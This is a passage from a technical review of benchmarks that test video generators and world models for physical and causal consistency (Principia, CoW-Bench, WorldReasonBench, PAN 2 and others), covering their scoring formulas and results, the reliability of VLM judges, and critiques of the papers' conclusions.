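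Discarded videos get a Physical Invariance score of zero, so the totals partly measure whether a model produced any usable motion. PyramidalFlow and LTX-Video had more than 45% of their videos discarded, largely because objects stood still. Veo 3 and Kling rarely produced motionless objects, but objects in their videos multiplied or disappeared.

The measurements seem fairly robust. When Tragoudaras and colleagues shifted the tracked positions at random or deleted up to a fifth of them, the total score changed by at most 3%. The total score also agreed reasonably well with three people's ratings of 42 videos, with a rank correlation of 0.71. A VLM that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge physics did much worse, passing only 23.6% of the real recordings and 13.9% of the generated videos.

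### Principia

In *Principia*, released in September 2026, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) extended their two-ball test to eight kinds of motion. They filmed 401 scenes with two objects each and edited the backgrounds and lighting of the first frames to get 529. The two objects in a scene obey the same law but differ in one respect, such as height, mass or length. Small flaws in a set-up could look like violations of physics, so they used mechanical guides to release most of the pairs together, and machined the solid and hollow cylinders to match in mass and size within 5%.

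A generator gets the first frame and a prompt. A tracking program then measures the two objects, and the law supplies two quantities, $F_1$ and $F_2$, that should be equal. The score is

$$S = 1 - \frac{|F_1 - F_2|}{|F_1| + |F_2|}$$

For the two balls, $F_1$ is $h_1/h_2$ and $F_2$ is $(t_1/t_2)^2$. If the ball that should land after 20 frames lands after 30, $F_1$ is 0.25, $F_2$ is $(10/30)^2 = 0.11$, and the score is 0.62. For projectiles and momentum, the score is the share of scenes in which the correct object travels farther. In every test, a video scores zero if its objects don't move in roughly the expected direction.

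| What should hold | Real footage | Wan2.2-5B | Wan2.2-14B | Gemini Omni | Veo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity: fall times fit the heights | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Restitution: both balls rebound to the same share of their drop | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Friction: light and heavy blocks slide down together | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Rotational inertia: a solid cylinder beats a hollow one by the right margin | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
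| Projectile: the ball from higher up lands farther away | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Momentum: a faster ball or a lighter block means a longer slide | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Spring: stretch fits the mass | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Pendulum: periods fit the lengths | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Overall | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

The two Cosmos-2.5 models, which the table leaves out, scored 0.15 and 0.20, so no generator exceeded 0.42. But the formula is lenient, giving 0.67 to a video in which one quantity is twice the other and 0.50 to one in which it is three times the other. Averages this low probably come more from videos that got zero because the basic motion never happened than from slightly wrong physics. Thozhiyoor and colleagues describe examples in which the smaller Cosmos model left balls hovering in the air and cylinders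 standing still on their ramps.

The high scores also need careful interpretation. In theory, a solid cylinder reaches the bottom in about 87% of the time that a thin hollow one takes, but a model that rolls both down together would still score about 0.93, practically the same as real footage. On the friction test, moving both blocks together is correct and earns full marks. Wan2.2-14B and Gemini Omni get their best scores on these two tests, which may only mean that they are good at giving two similar objects the same motion.

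In tests by Thozhiyoor and colleagues, the larger Wan and Cosmos models scored higher overall than the smaller ones, though some individual results got worse. The overall score doubled for Wan, with gains on seven of the eight tests, and rose from 0.15 to 0.20 for Cosmos, with gains on five. The paper concludes that making a network larger does not improve its physical consistency, but these results support only the weaker claim that the improvement is uneven. The two Wan models also generate video at different frame rates, so size may not explain the whole difference between their scores.

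They also call visual quality and physical fidelity "nearly orthogonal", because all six generators score around 0.8 on VBench. These scores show that VBench would not have revealed the large differences in physics, but they are too similar to show whether visual quality and physical fidelity are related.

Thozhiyoor and colleagues test the VLMs' perception of the same laws by having them answer "pass" or "fail" for each finished video. They simulated the violations, such as a long pendulum that swings faster than a short one, because nobody can film them. Gemini 3 Flash got 66.1% right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 54.5%, Qwen-4B 54.1% and Qwen-32B 50.0%. Guessing gives about 50% if passes and failures are equally common. Gemini 3 Flash did well on springs (89.5%) and friction (84.0%) but got only 46.5% on the rolling cylinders, where the correct difference in timing is small.

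The larger Qwen model did slightly worse than the smaller one, so these results don't suggest that size helps VLMs. The VLMs' percentages and the generators' scores are on different scales. A VLM can get 50% by guessing, but a generator has to produce two moving objects and get their relation right to within a factor of three. Gemini 3 Flash's 66% therefore doesn't show that it is better at physics than a generator that scored 0.42.

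### Beyond mechanics

Ratios that need no conversion to metres or seconds also exist outside mechanics. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, which a lab at Einsia AI published with university researchers in October 2026, is a benchmark of 40 tasks that cover light, liquids, melting, magnetism and surface tension as well as mechanics. In one mechanics task, a ball is thrown at 45° and lands at the height it started from. Its greatest height above that level must be a quarter of the horizontal distance it covers, whatever its speed or the strength of gravity.

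Most errors $e$ become a score between 0 and 1 through

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + |e|/a}$$

where $a$ is the error that halves the score. For two pendulums of different lengths, $e$ is the relative error in the ratio of the squared periods, and $a$ is 0.2, so a ratio that is 20% off earns half marks. The average over a task's measurements is the physics score $P$, out of 100. A VLM separately gives a consistency score $C$ for whether the required objects and events are visible and continuous. The total is $0.15\,C + 0.85\,P$, but the physics part counts only if $C$ is at least 80.

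Seedance 2.5 scored highest of the eight generators, with 57.8 out of 100, followed by MiniMax-H3 with 54.9. CogVideoX1.5 came last with 18.8. All eight scored above 93 on the water levels in connected vessels, which an almost motionless video can get right. On free fall, every video passed the consistency check, but the average total was 26.6. Up to 15 of those points come from consistency, so the score for physics alone was roughly 14 to 17 out of 100. None of the models scored any physics points on the test of floating ice with a stone inside, where the water level should drop as the ice melts.

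To check the measuring programs, the researchers made 480 simple animations that obey the physical laws, and these scored 97.5 on average. This shows that the programs work on clean pictures, but they may still fail on the smears and distortions of generated video. When the programs ranked pairs of generated videos, they agreed with a human rater in 52% of cases. A VLM that scored the physics directly agreed in 43%, and human raters agreed with each other in only 57%. People's impressions are a poor standard for checking the measurements, because few people can see that a pendulum's period is 20% too long.

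### Laws or remembered cases

All these benchmarks test finished models whose training data the testers don't control. If a ball falls too slowly, they can't tell whether the model can't learn the law or was trained on too much slow-motion footage. Kang, Yue and colleagues therefore trained their own generators on videos from a two-dimensional simulator in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2025, first released in November 2024). The videos show coloured balls that move at constant speed, collide without losing energy or fly in a parabola.

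The training sets had 30,000 to 3 million videos, and the main models had 22 million to 310 million parameters. Each model received three frames, enough to work out the speed of every ball, and generated the rest. Kang and colleagues located the balls by colour and calculated the average velocity error:

$$e = \frac{1}{N|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t \in T}\left|v_t^i - \hat{v}_t^i\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of balls, $T$ is the set of usable frames, $v_t^i$ is the measured velocity of ball $i$ in frame $t$, and $\hat{v}_t^i$ is its velocity in the simulator. The simulator is deterministic, so only one continuation is correct. Even the simulator's own videos have an error of 0.010 at constant speed, because measuring velocity from pixels is imprecise.

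For balls within the training range of speeds and sizes, the smallest model with the least data had an error of 0.022, and a 310-million-parameter model with the most data had an error of 0.012, almost as low as possible. For balls outside that range, the same large model had an error of 0.427, about 35 times as high. More data didn't reliably reduce the error outside the range. A 90-million-parameter model had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 training videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

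Kang and colleagues then looked at how the models fail. They trained one model only on fast balls, mirroring half of the motion so that balls moved in both directions. When given a slow ball moving right, this model sometimes made it turn round and move left. Another model, trained on red balls and blue squares, turned blue balls into squares right after the opening frames in all 1,400 tests of this kind. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models copy the most similar training case instead of applying a rule, and that they match cases by colour first, then size, speed and shape.

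*How Far is Video Generation from World Model?* reports results more favourable than the conclusion on its project page, which is that "video generation fails to learn physical laws from video data, even with scaling." Models trained on collisions with a block of speeds missing from the middle of the range still handled those speeds well. The models also learned to recombine familiar objects. In scenes with four objects out of eight possible types, people judged 67% of the videos of new combinations to be physically wrong when the models had trained on 6 combinations, but only 10% when they had trained on 60.

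The number of videos grew tenfold along with the number of combinations, so either could have caused that improvement. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) separates the two for image generators and finds that the variety of combinations matters more than the size of the dataset.

Other work supports the view that generators depend on familiar cases. In *Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* (2025), a fine-tuned Cosmos model often left objects in mid-air when the researchers removed the ground. When they added more objects, the objects merged before they touched. A simulator with an explicit three-dimensional state handled both changes, although its training data contained only single objects hitting the ground. The survey *World Models* also concludes that generators do not enforce physical laws, although they learn regularities that correlate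 with them.

The clearest evidence that video generators can learn at least some general rules comes from puzzles. *ViDecide* (2026) trained them on Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, with up to three boxes, and on a board game with boards of up to 8 × 8 squares. It then tested them with four or five boxes and on 9 × 9 boards. Models that generate all frames together solved almost none of these larger puzzles, while models that generate one frame after another solved 32% to 51%, and up to 74% after further training. Kang and colleagues' models also generated all frames together, so part of their negative result may come from that design. But puzzles have discrete moves, and handling more boxes is different from extrapolating to a new speed, so the result may not carry over to mechanics.

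Targeted training can also correct much of a model's behaviour. Thozhiyoor and colleagues trained a small add-on for Wan 5B on only 100 simulated drops of single balls. Mean gravity rose from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s², and in scenes with two balls, which the add-on had never seen, the average lag shrank from −4.2 frames to about −1. The model can therefore produce better falls, but the test heights came from the same range as the training heights, and two falling balls combine two familiar falls, so Kang and colleagues would expect success here too. *PISA Experiments* (2025) also improved falling motion by training on simulated drops, with larger gains on simulated scenes than on real ones.

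### Short falls and wrong events

Free fall is brief, which limits how precisely anyone can measure it. A drop of half a metre takes 0.32 seconds, or fewer than eight frames at 24 frames a second. A one-frame error in tracking the landing changes the calculated gravity by about a quarter. *Does a Higher Frame Rate Improve the Measurement of g?* (2026) tested this on real experiments and found that lower frame rates generally gave more scattered results and larger errors for free fall. Generated videos often have only 16 or 24 frames a second, so a test can detect a fall at a fifth of Earth's gravity but not a small deviation from Earth's gravity in a single clip.

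Camera movement has little effect on most of Principia's ratios. When Thozhiyoor and colleagues simulated a 10% sideways pan on real recordings, only the projectile score changed much, falling from 1.00 to 0.42. Distorted objects are a bigger problem, because the tracker is least reliable on the worst generated footage. Principia doesn't automatically separate a missing or deformed object from a violation of the law it tests.

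The equations also restrict what a tester can check, since they work for a few rigid objects that stay in view but not for a splash or a crumpling cloth, which have no single position to track. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* includes liquids by measuring a simple property, such as the height of the surface, which reveals little about how the liquid moved.

A video can also satisfy a law while showing the wrong event. If a ball rolls through a domino without slowing down, its energy and momentum stay constant. The same is true if the ball never moves, so Morpheus has to discard motionless videos. Checking that the domino falls with the right acceleration would also miss a causal error, because a domino that topples by itself before the ball arrives can still accelerate correctly.

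## Checklists scored by people and by vision-language models

With a checklist, an evaluator watches the video and decides whether each stated condition holds. Checklists can therefore cover events that a tester can't check with an equation, such as whether a domino fell before the ball reached it, or whether the books in a drawer are still there when it reopens. The evaluator can be a person or a VLM, and the choice affects how trustworthy the score is.

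### How CoW-Bench is built

*The Trinity of Consistency as a Defining Principle for General World Models* divides the tasks in CoW-Bench by three kinds of consistency. Modal consistency means the output follows the text and images the model received. Spatial consistency means the scene forms a coherent three-dimensional space, and temporal consistency means it changes in an orderly and plausible way. There are three families of tasks for each kind and three for each pair of kinds, 18 in all. The maze family has 50 samples and the others have 69 to 91 each, for a total of 1,485.

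In one modal task, the model has to give a fish the texture of a butterfly without giving it wings. In a spatial task, a drawer full of books slowly closes. In a task that combines modal and temporal consistency, a phone screen has to stay black until someone presses a button.

Every family has five questions, which draw on a shared library of 16 checks. "Identity lock", for example, tests whether the model keeps the target object without swapping, duplicating or replacing it. "Constraint non-relaxation" tests whether the model replaces an unusual requirement with a more common one, such as a rare material with an ordinary one. Other checks cover extra objects, the order of stages, and which object is in front of which. Because several families reuse the same check, a tester can see whether a model makes the same mistake in different kinds of task.

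CoW-Bench mainly tests whether a scene stays coherent and follows instructions, and only occasionally whether it obeys physics. None of its 16 checks mentions gravity, force or speed, although some families have a question about whether a change follows a rule.

The evaluator gives each question 0 for a clear failure, 1 for a partial or ambiguous result and 2 for clear success. With $s_{nq}$ as the score of sample $n$ on question $q$, a family with $N$ samples has the score

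$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{5} s_{nq}$$

which runs from 0 to 10. The total is the average of the 18 family scores, multiplied by 10 to give a number out of 100. All families count equally, so one maze affects the total almost twice as much as one sample from the largest families.

### Scoring a burning candle

In one of CoW-Bench's examples of slow change, a candle burns down over a simulated hour. The evaluator sees four frames in a grid. Suppose the candle gets shorter over the first three frames, but in the fourth it is as tall as it was in the second.

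| Question | What the frames show | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Does the subject stay the same? | The same candle throughout | 2 |
| Does it change in the right direction? | It shrinks, then grows back a little | 1 |
| Does the speed fit the process? | It burns down less than it should in an hour | 1 |
| Are there plausible stages in between? | Yes, but they barely differ | 1 |
| Does the change follow the rule? | Burning uses up wax, except in the last frame | 1 |

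The sample scores 6 out of 10. The frames and scores are invented, but the scores are close to Sora's real averages for slow change, which add up to 5.80. Sora averaged 1.95 for keeping the subject the same and between 0.91 and 0.99 on each of the other questions.

A video in which the candle never changed would still earn 2 points for keeping the same candle. HunyuanVideo, an open video generator, seems to have earned many of its points this way. It scored 3.06 on slow change, 2.00 of which came from keeping the subject the same. On local edits, where the model has to change one detail of a scene, it scored only 0.30 out of 2 for making the requested change. It still scored 6.89 out of 10 overall because it got nearly full marks for leaving the rest of the scene alone and adding nothing.

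Adding up the answers on a checklist therefore rewards a model for doing little. Tragoudaras and colleagues dealt with this problem in Morpheus by discarding videos in which hardly anything moved. CoW-Bench has no such filter, so its scores for individual questions are more informative than its totals.

### Results

The table shows seven of the 19 models. The total is out of 100 and the family scores are out of 10.

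| Model | Output | Total | One stable world | Slow change | Occlusion during motion | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-image-1.5 | Images | 85.62 | 9.23 | 8.65 | 8.20 | 7.26 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Images | 82.57 | 8.88 | 8.39 | 8.65 | 4.46 |
| Emu3.5 | Images | 77.76 | 8.77 | 5.31 | 9.22 | 5.58 |
| Kling | Video | 73.96 | 9.10 | 5.17 | 9.30 | 5.30 |
| Sora | Video | 73.66 | 9.32 | 5.80 | 9.25 | 4.17 |
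| SkyReels-V2 | Video | 65.37 | 8.89 | 4.03 | 8.18 | 3.66 |
| HunyuanVideo | Video | 54.63 | 8.62 | 3.06 | 6.79 | 2.08 |

Sora had the highest score of all 19 models for keeping one stable world, where the subject, its attributes and its surroundings have to persist. HunyuanVideo scored 8.62 for stability. *The Trinity of Consistency* concludes that keeping a scene stable is becoming largely solved, and that models now struggle to change a scene according to a rule. The results support this, though a scene is easier to keep stable if little happens in it.

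In the mazes, Sora and Kling often made legal-looking moves and kept the walls in place, but they rarely started at the right point and reached the right goal. A model can produce convincing movement one moment at a time, but to solve the maze it must also keep track of where the path started and where it has to end.

The video generators tested are no longer current, so these scores are weak evidence of what the best ones can do in late 2026. In the full results, the scores for two spatial families, planar layout and occlusion, are swapped between the overall table and the detailed table.

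### Why image generators came first

GPT-image-1.5, Nano Banana Pro and two other commercial image generators each had a total score more than four points higher than Sora's and Kling's. The open model Emu3.5 had a total about four points higher than Sora's and Kling's. On prompts with several requirements, Emu3.5 scored 8.61 out of 10, compared with 8.38 for Sora and 5.63 for Kling.

This may be partly because image generators follow instructions better. *The Trinity of Consistency* suggests this explanation for slow change, where the prompt describes the process in words. An image generator that has learned the stages of a burning candle can draw them one by one.

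The set-up also helps image generators, because they can draw any four moments of the process, while a video generator has to fit the whole process into one clip. The prompts for slow change average only 3.3 words, which leaves little room to say how much time should pass. A correct eight-second video of a candle burning at normal speed should show the candle hardly getting shorter, and it would lose points on most of the questions.

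Four stills also hide most of the errors that only a video can contain. An eight-second clip at 24 frames a second has 192 frames, and the evaluator sees only four of them. An object could vanish and return between two of the sampled frames. In a maze, four positions don't show whether the marker went through a wall. One of the 16 checks requires changes to be smooth, but four stills can't show smoothness, and an image generator produces nothing between its four pictures that could be jerky. The paper reports that image generators tend to jump from one state to the next and sometimes put the states in the wrong order.

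Video generators did best where continuous motion matters most. Kling and Sora had the two highest scores for occlusion during motion, with GPT-image-1.5 about a point behind. GPT-image-1.5's first place is good evidence that it can depict the stages of many processes accurately, but not that it can simulate how one stage turns into the next.

### Three claimed differences from question answering

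*The Trinity of Consistency* contrasts CoW-Bench with UniBench and MANBench in three ways. The first is that UniBench and MANBench test perception while CoW-Bench tests simulation. This is true of the models under test.

The second is that a list of constraints can register gradual failures, unlike a fixed answer key. CoW-Bench gives partial credit, and many different videos can earn full marks, but its scale has only three steps and the best answer to each question is always the same. The evaluator is in effect taking a short multiple-choice test about four pictures. A perception test could give partial credit in the same way, so the advantage comes from having the model generate the scene, where it can make errors that a question wouldn't have mentioned.

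Last, the paper claims that MANBench is hard because it requires deep reasoning and broad knowledge, while CoW-Bench is hard because space, time and instructions constrain each other. As evidence, it says that even GPT-4V, a strong reasoner, fails on tasks that combine two kinds of consistency. But GPT-4V is a VLM that answers in text, and the paper's results don't include it.

The scores don't show that combining two kinds of consistency makes tasks harder. GPT-image-1.5 averages 8.47 on the nine families that test one kind and 8.65 on the nine that test two. Sora averages 7.37 and 7.36, and Kling 7.07 and 7.72. Mazes are hard for nearly every model, but other combined tasks are among the easiest in the benchmark. The families also differ in many other ways, so combining two kinds of consistency may still add some difficulty.

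### Checklists with human labels

In *WorldModelBench*, Li, Fang and colleagues had people score the videos. The benchmark has 350 pairs of text and image conditions from seven application areas and 56 narrower ones. They collected 67,000 human labels on videos from 14 models, or about 14 labels per video if every model made one video for each pair.

The labels cover instruction following, physics and, to a small extent, the quality of single frames and of the motion. Instruction following has four levels, so a video can earn partial credit. For physics, annotators mark each of five common violations as present or absent. In one example, two models produce equally attractive videos, but one shows a robot arm hanging in the air without support. Another typical violation is an object that changes size, and so gains or loses mass.

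A fixed list of violations is easier to apply consistently than a general question about realism, but the score can include only the violations on the list. For example, if the list covers only objects that change size or float, annotators can't record the error when a ball bounces back before it reaches the wall.

WorldReasonBench, released in May 2026, instead uses questions written separately for each scene. Its cases fall into four areas: world knowledge, human behaviour, logic, and information such as text or data that has to stay intact. About 28% of the questions are about facts in the picture, 27% about causes and mechanisms, 25% about details, and 20% about order and timing.

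Wu and colleagues combine the share of correct answers, $A$, with the average accuracy on questions about order and mechanism, $D$:

$$\text{Score} = A^{0.8} \cdot D^{0.2}$$

A model with $A = 0.40$ and $D = 0.20$ gets 0.35 instead of 0.40, so weak dynamics lower the score only moderately. The table shows scores out of 100 for four of the five commercial generators and, in each row, the best of the six open ones.

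| Area | Seedance 2.0 | Veo 3.1 Fast | Sora 2 | Kling | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 43.2 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 42.2 | 22.9 |
| Human behaviour | 35.9 | 35.1 | 44.7 | 32.5 | 22.8 |
| Logic | 31.7 | 25.7 | 25.9 | 22.4 | 16.4 |
| Information | 47.6 | 28.6 | 37.3 | 35.7 | 24.7 |
| Overall | 39.8 | 35.3 | 34.3 | 32.7 | 17.9 |

The commercial models scored about twice as high as the open ones, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two groups didn't overlap. The ranking of the commercial models was less clear, since a different model led in nearly every area.

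Wu and colleagues also had the same VLM, Qwen3.5-27B, rate each video from 1 to 5 for reasoning, temporal consistency and visual appeal. For human behaviour, Kling came first of all 11 models on these ratings, with 87.2 out of 100, but last of the five commercial models on the specific questions. Visual appeal makes up 30% of the rating, which accounts for some of the difference.

VLMs also produce most of the test material in WorldReasonBench. Qwen3.5 models describe the starting images and write the prompts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the questions and expected answers. Two trained people checked a random subset. To test judge models against human opinion, Wu and colleagues had 15 trained annotators rate videos on the same three scales, then turned the ratings into about 6,000 pairs of videos, each labeled with a preference or a near tie.

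### Who scored CoW-Bench

*The Trinity of Consistency* criticises other benchmarks for relying on judges such as GPT-4o and Gemini, and claims that purely visual judges "will never distinguish between physical simulation and visual deception". It argues that VLMs are poor at perceiving properties like friction and viscosity, and that they give high scores to smooth videos even when the motion breaks Newton's third law. It adds that detailed scoring guides don't solve the problem because they still lack a physics engine's record of what should have happened.

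CoW-Bench is a detailed guide for scoring visual output. Its instructions begin by giving the evaluator the role of an expert and end with a required output format, as prompts for language models usually do, which suggests that the evaluator is a model. The paper doesn't name the model or give a figure for its agreement with human ratings. It mentions frame-by-frame ground truth about the physical state, but the instructions limit the evaluator to the four sampled frames.

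The judge is unnamed and its scores weren't compared with people's, so we can't tell how much of the 12-point gap between GPT-image-1.5 and Sora comes from the judge rather than the models. Large differences, such as the one between HunyuanVideo's 0.30 for making the requested edit and its 1.97 for leaving everything else unchanged, are less likely to come from the judge.

### How well judges agree with people

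In studies that compare VLM judges with people, the two agree moderately. *WFM-Eval* (Khose, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected human verdicts on 468 videos of robots handling objects and asked VLMs whether the robot had completed its task. The best judge, Kimi-K2.5, matched the human verdicts 74.4% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the judge's passes that were deserved) and recall (the share of real successes that it passed), was 69.5%. The completion rates based on its verdicts correlated only weakly with the human ones, at 0.29, which is not statistically significant.

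Among the judges, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5-14B passed too many videos, while the older Qwen2.5-VL failed too many. Khose and colleagues found that combining the judges did not remove the problem. Averaging a lenient judge with a strict one can bring the overall pass rate closer to the human one, but it can't add information that neither judge has. If neither can see whether the gripper closed on the cup, averaging their verdicts won't reveal whether it did.

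Newer judges still agree only partly with human annotators. *PAN 2* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a world model and a test of six abilities. Its judge, Qwen3.8-27B, scores videos sampled at eight frames per second. The rank correlation between its scores and those of human annotators was 0.46 for videos of a single action (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.58) and 0.62 for plans with several steps (0.48 to 0.72).

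People also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any judge can match their answers. On the videos that all three annotators labelled, pairs gave the same answer about 80% of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached only 0.58 for single actions and 0.55 for plans. A judge more accurate than the annotators would lose agreement whenever it detected an error they had missed.

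### What a judge's errors do to a score

A simulation test with a VLM judge is only as good as the judge's perception. Suppose a generator really meets a share $p$ of the conditions. The judge passes a fraction $a$ of the conditions that the video meets and wrongly passes a fraction $b$ of those that it doesn't. The reported score is then

$$\text{Reported score} = a\,p + b\,(1-p)$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.4$, a generator that meets 30% of the conditions scores 55%, and one that meets 60% scores 70%. Both scores are too high, and the gap between them is 15 points instead of 30. The order is still correct because the judge's error rates are the same for both generators.

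If smooth, attractive video makes a judge more lenient, the share of unmet conditions that the judge wrongly passes, $b$, is higher for the better-looking generator, and a worse simulator can get a higher score. Suppose a rough-looking generator meets 50% of the conditions and a polished one meets 40%. If the judge wrongly fails 10% of the met conditions for both, and wrongly passes 20% of the unmet conditions for the first and 50% for the second, the reported scores are 55% and 66%.

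Averaging over more videos doesn't reduce the error, because it is systematic. A confidence interval calculated from the videos doesn't account for this error, so a narrow interval can give a false impression of certainty.

Perception tests give a rough idea of how large $b$ might be. In Principia, most VLMs did little or no better than guessing at whether a video obeyed a simple law of motion, but some of the violations were only small differences in timing. A VLM will do better at noticing that a cup has disappeared, so the same VLM can be an adequate judge of one checklist item and nearly useless for another.

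### Narrower questions and outside tools

One way to reduce these errors is to ask the judge simpler questions. Chen and colleagues use yes-or-no questions with expected answers and add further questions to exclude trivial passes. For example, if an object has to stay on a table while the camera turns away, they also ask whether the camera turned away. Judges can also answer "unclear", in which case the question usually doesn't count. Such exclusions removed less than 1% of verdicts.

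Some properties, such as camera movement, are better measured by a program. Chen and colleagues estimate the camera's path from the geometry of the video and compare it with the instruction. In one clip from the generator Cosmos 3, the judge confirmed that the viewer looked up at a kite and turned round to find a pole. But the estimated path had no upward tilt and turned only 11 degrees, so both steps failed.

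Khose and colleagues go further and replace the judge's verdict with a calculation for two of their three measures. Another model, Molmo-7B, points to each object in every frame. A program compares these positions with a recording of the same task and counts how often an object appears from nowhere, disappears, drifts away from its proper position or jumps. Objects that appear from nowhere add most to the severity score and drift adds least, because Khose and colleagues consider invented objects the most harmful for a robot that learns from the videos.

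With this method, the ranking of five generators depended heavily on the dataset. Cosmos Predict2 came first on GR1, a set of videos of a humanoid robot, but last on AgiBot, which shows a two-armed robot in kitchens, while HunyuanVideo 1.5 rose from third on GR1 to first on AgiBot. In a separate test, robot policies based on Predict2 succeeded 95.5% of the time, and those based on its successor, Predict2.5, succeeded 86.7% of the time. Predict2 had hallucinated fewer objects than Predict2.5 on GR1. This fits the idea that hallucinated objects mislead a robot, but the comparison covers only two models.

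Khose and colleagues' method removes some of the bias a judge would introduce, but errors by Molmo affect every result. Comparing each generated video with a single reference recording also penalises videos in which the robot completes the task by a different route.

### Repeated verdicts

Judges tend to mark steps as completed too readily, so Chen and colleagues check every "yes" five more times. Each time, they prompt the judge to look for evidence that the step was not completed, and a single "no" overturns the verdict.

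Suppose a judge overlooks a certain failure 80% of the time. If its verdicts were independent, requiring six passing verdicts in a row would let the failure through only 26% of the time. But the rule also rejects good steps. A judge that recognises a completed step 95% of the time would confirm it six times in a row only 74% of the time, and a flawless five-step plan would pass 21% of the time.

Repeated verdicts by one model on one video aren't independent, so both effects are smaller in practice. If the model can't detect an error, it will miss it all six times, as with the camera movements in the Cosmos 3 clip. Still, the judge may have wrongly failed some of the plans in this test. The best generator, PAN 2 itself, completed 75.1% of the steps but only 34.0% of the plans in full, and wrongly rejected steps affect the second figure more.

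The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, is a close relative of Qwen3.6-27B, which wrote the captions that PAN 2 learned from. It might also give higher scores to videos that match the way Qwen models describe a scene. The comparison with annotators covers videos from four models, but an overall correlation doesn't show whether the judge scores all four without bias.

### Trained judges

Human labels can also be used to train a judge. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter model on their labels, and its error in predicting violations was 9.9% lower than that of GPT-4o, a much larger general model. A small judge like this takes little compute to run and doesn't change when a company updates its product.

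A fine-tuned judge may not work as well outside the videos it learned from. For example, the physics judge that Tragoudaras and colleagues tried gave failing marks to most of their real recordings. Generators also change quickly, so a judge trained on floating robot arms and objects that change size may miss the subtler errors of later models.

Li and colleagues also trained a video generator by rewarding it for videos that their judge rated highly, and they report a noticeable improvement. However, a judge used to train a generator is no longer an independent test of it, because the generator may have learned to avoid the errors that the judge can detect.

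In the last stage of PAN 2's training, the developers rewarded the model according to 13 questions from VisionReward, a judge trained on human preferences, and the gains were uneven. On their own test, the score for carrying out actions in order rose from 78.8% to 87.3%, but the score for camera control fell from 74.7% to 71.6%, and physical consistency did not improve. Chen and colleagues explain that the reward is less reliable on physics and favours steady, lively camera movement over movement that follows the prompt. They released a weighted average of the model before and after this stage, which recovered the lost camera control but gave up some of the gain in following actions.

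### What the checklists leave out

Chen and colleagues also reviewed 15 benchmarks for video generators and world models, including VBench, Physics-IQ and WorldModelBench, to see which abilities they test. Nine test physical consistency directly. Only two, VBench-2.0 and StoryEval, directly test what the review calls causal coherence. Six others test it partly or only on some prompts, and the remaining seven don't test it.

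In this review, causal coherence means that the model carries out actions in the order given. In one new test case, a person has to unfold a stool before reaching for a jar on a high shelf, so skipping the stool changes the outcome. Models often merge such actions, leave one out or show only the final state. A ball knocking over a domino would count mainly as physical consistency, so the review doesn't show that benchmarks ignore cause and effect in general.

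The 15 benchmarks also don't include CoW-Bench or WorldReasonBench, which both include questions about the order of events. The review team had a reason to look for gaps because it was building a test to fill them, but it checked each entry against the benchmark's own paper.

Checking the order of events still doesn't test whether one causes the other. In CoW-Bench's phone example, the screen has to stay black until someone presses the button and then light up. An evaluator can confirm this order from a single video, but a model that makes screens light up a few seconds into every clip, whether or not anyone presses a button, could produce the same video.

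## Changing one cause and checking what changes in the video

As with CoW-Bench's phone screen, one video of a ball hitting a domino that then falls can't show whether the model would have made the domino fall without the ball. To find out, a tester has to change the cause, have the model generate the scene again, and check whether the right things change.

### Observation, intervention and counterfactual

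The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question. The first concerns observation: how likely is the domino to fall if we see a ball rolling towards it? The second concerns intervention: how likely is it to fall if we roll a ball towards it ourselves? The third concerns counterfactuals: this ball rolled and this domino fell, but would the domino have fallen without the ball? With $B$ for the rolling ball and $F$ for the fall, the three quantities are

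$$P(F \mid B), \qquad P(F \mid do(B)), \qquad P(F_{\text{no ball}} \mid B, F)$$

where $do$ stands for making something happen instead of just observing it. The first two can differ. Suppose that whenever a very light ball rolls in the training videos, a hidden thread also pulls over the domino. Seeing the ball then predicts the fall perfectly, but rolling the same ball without the thread would leave the domino standing. The third question is the most demanding, because everything else about that particular event has to stay the same, including details that no camera recorded.

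If a tester removes the domino from the tabletop scene, the ball should roll on past where the domino stood. If the tester makes the ball heavier but keeps its speed, the collision should slow the ball less and knock the domino away harder. In both cases, the ball should still go behind the screen and come out at the same moments as before. The first frame shows that the domino is gone, but a heavier ball can look the same as the original, so the tester has to state its mass in the prompt.

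Benchmarks usually describe pairs of test cases that differ in one cause as counterfactual. The term fits a simulator, which can rerun an event with a single change. A generator doesn't receive the outcome of the original event and only predicts what follows from two different starting points, which is closer to the second level of Pearl's causal hierarchy (intervention). CLEVRER's counterfactual questions are closer to the third level (counterfactuals), because the model receives video of the original collision before it answers.

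### Chains of events in CausalCascade

In *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (October 2026), Li and colleagues test both kinds of prediction, with and without a change, on a benchmark called CausalCascade. They built 50 scenes in the 3D program Blender, including branching rows of dominoes, seesaws, unstable stacks and Galton boards. In each scene, one event sets off a chain of others. For example, a ball rolls down a tilting plank and hits the first domino in a row.

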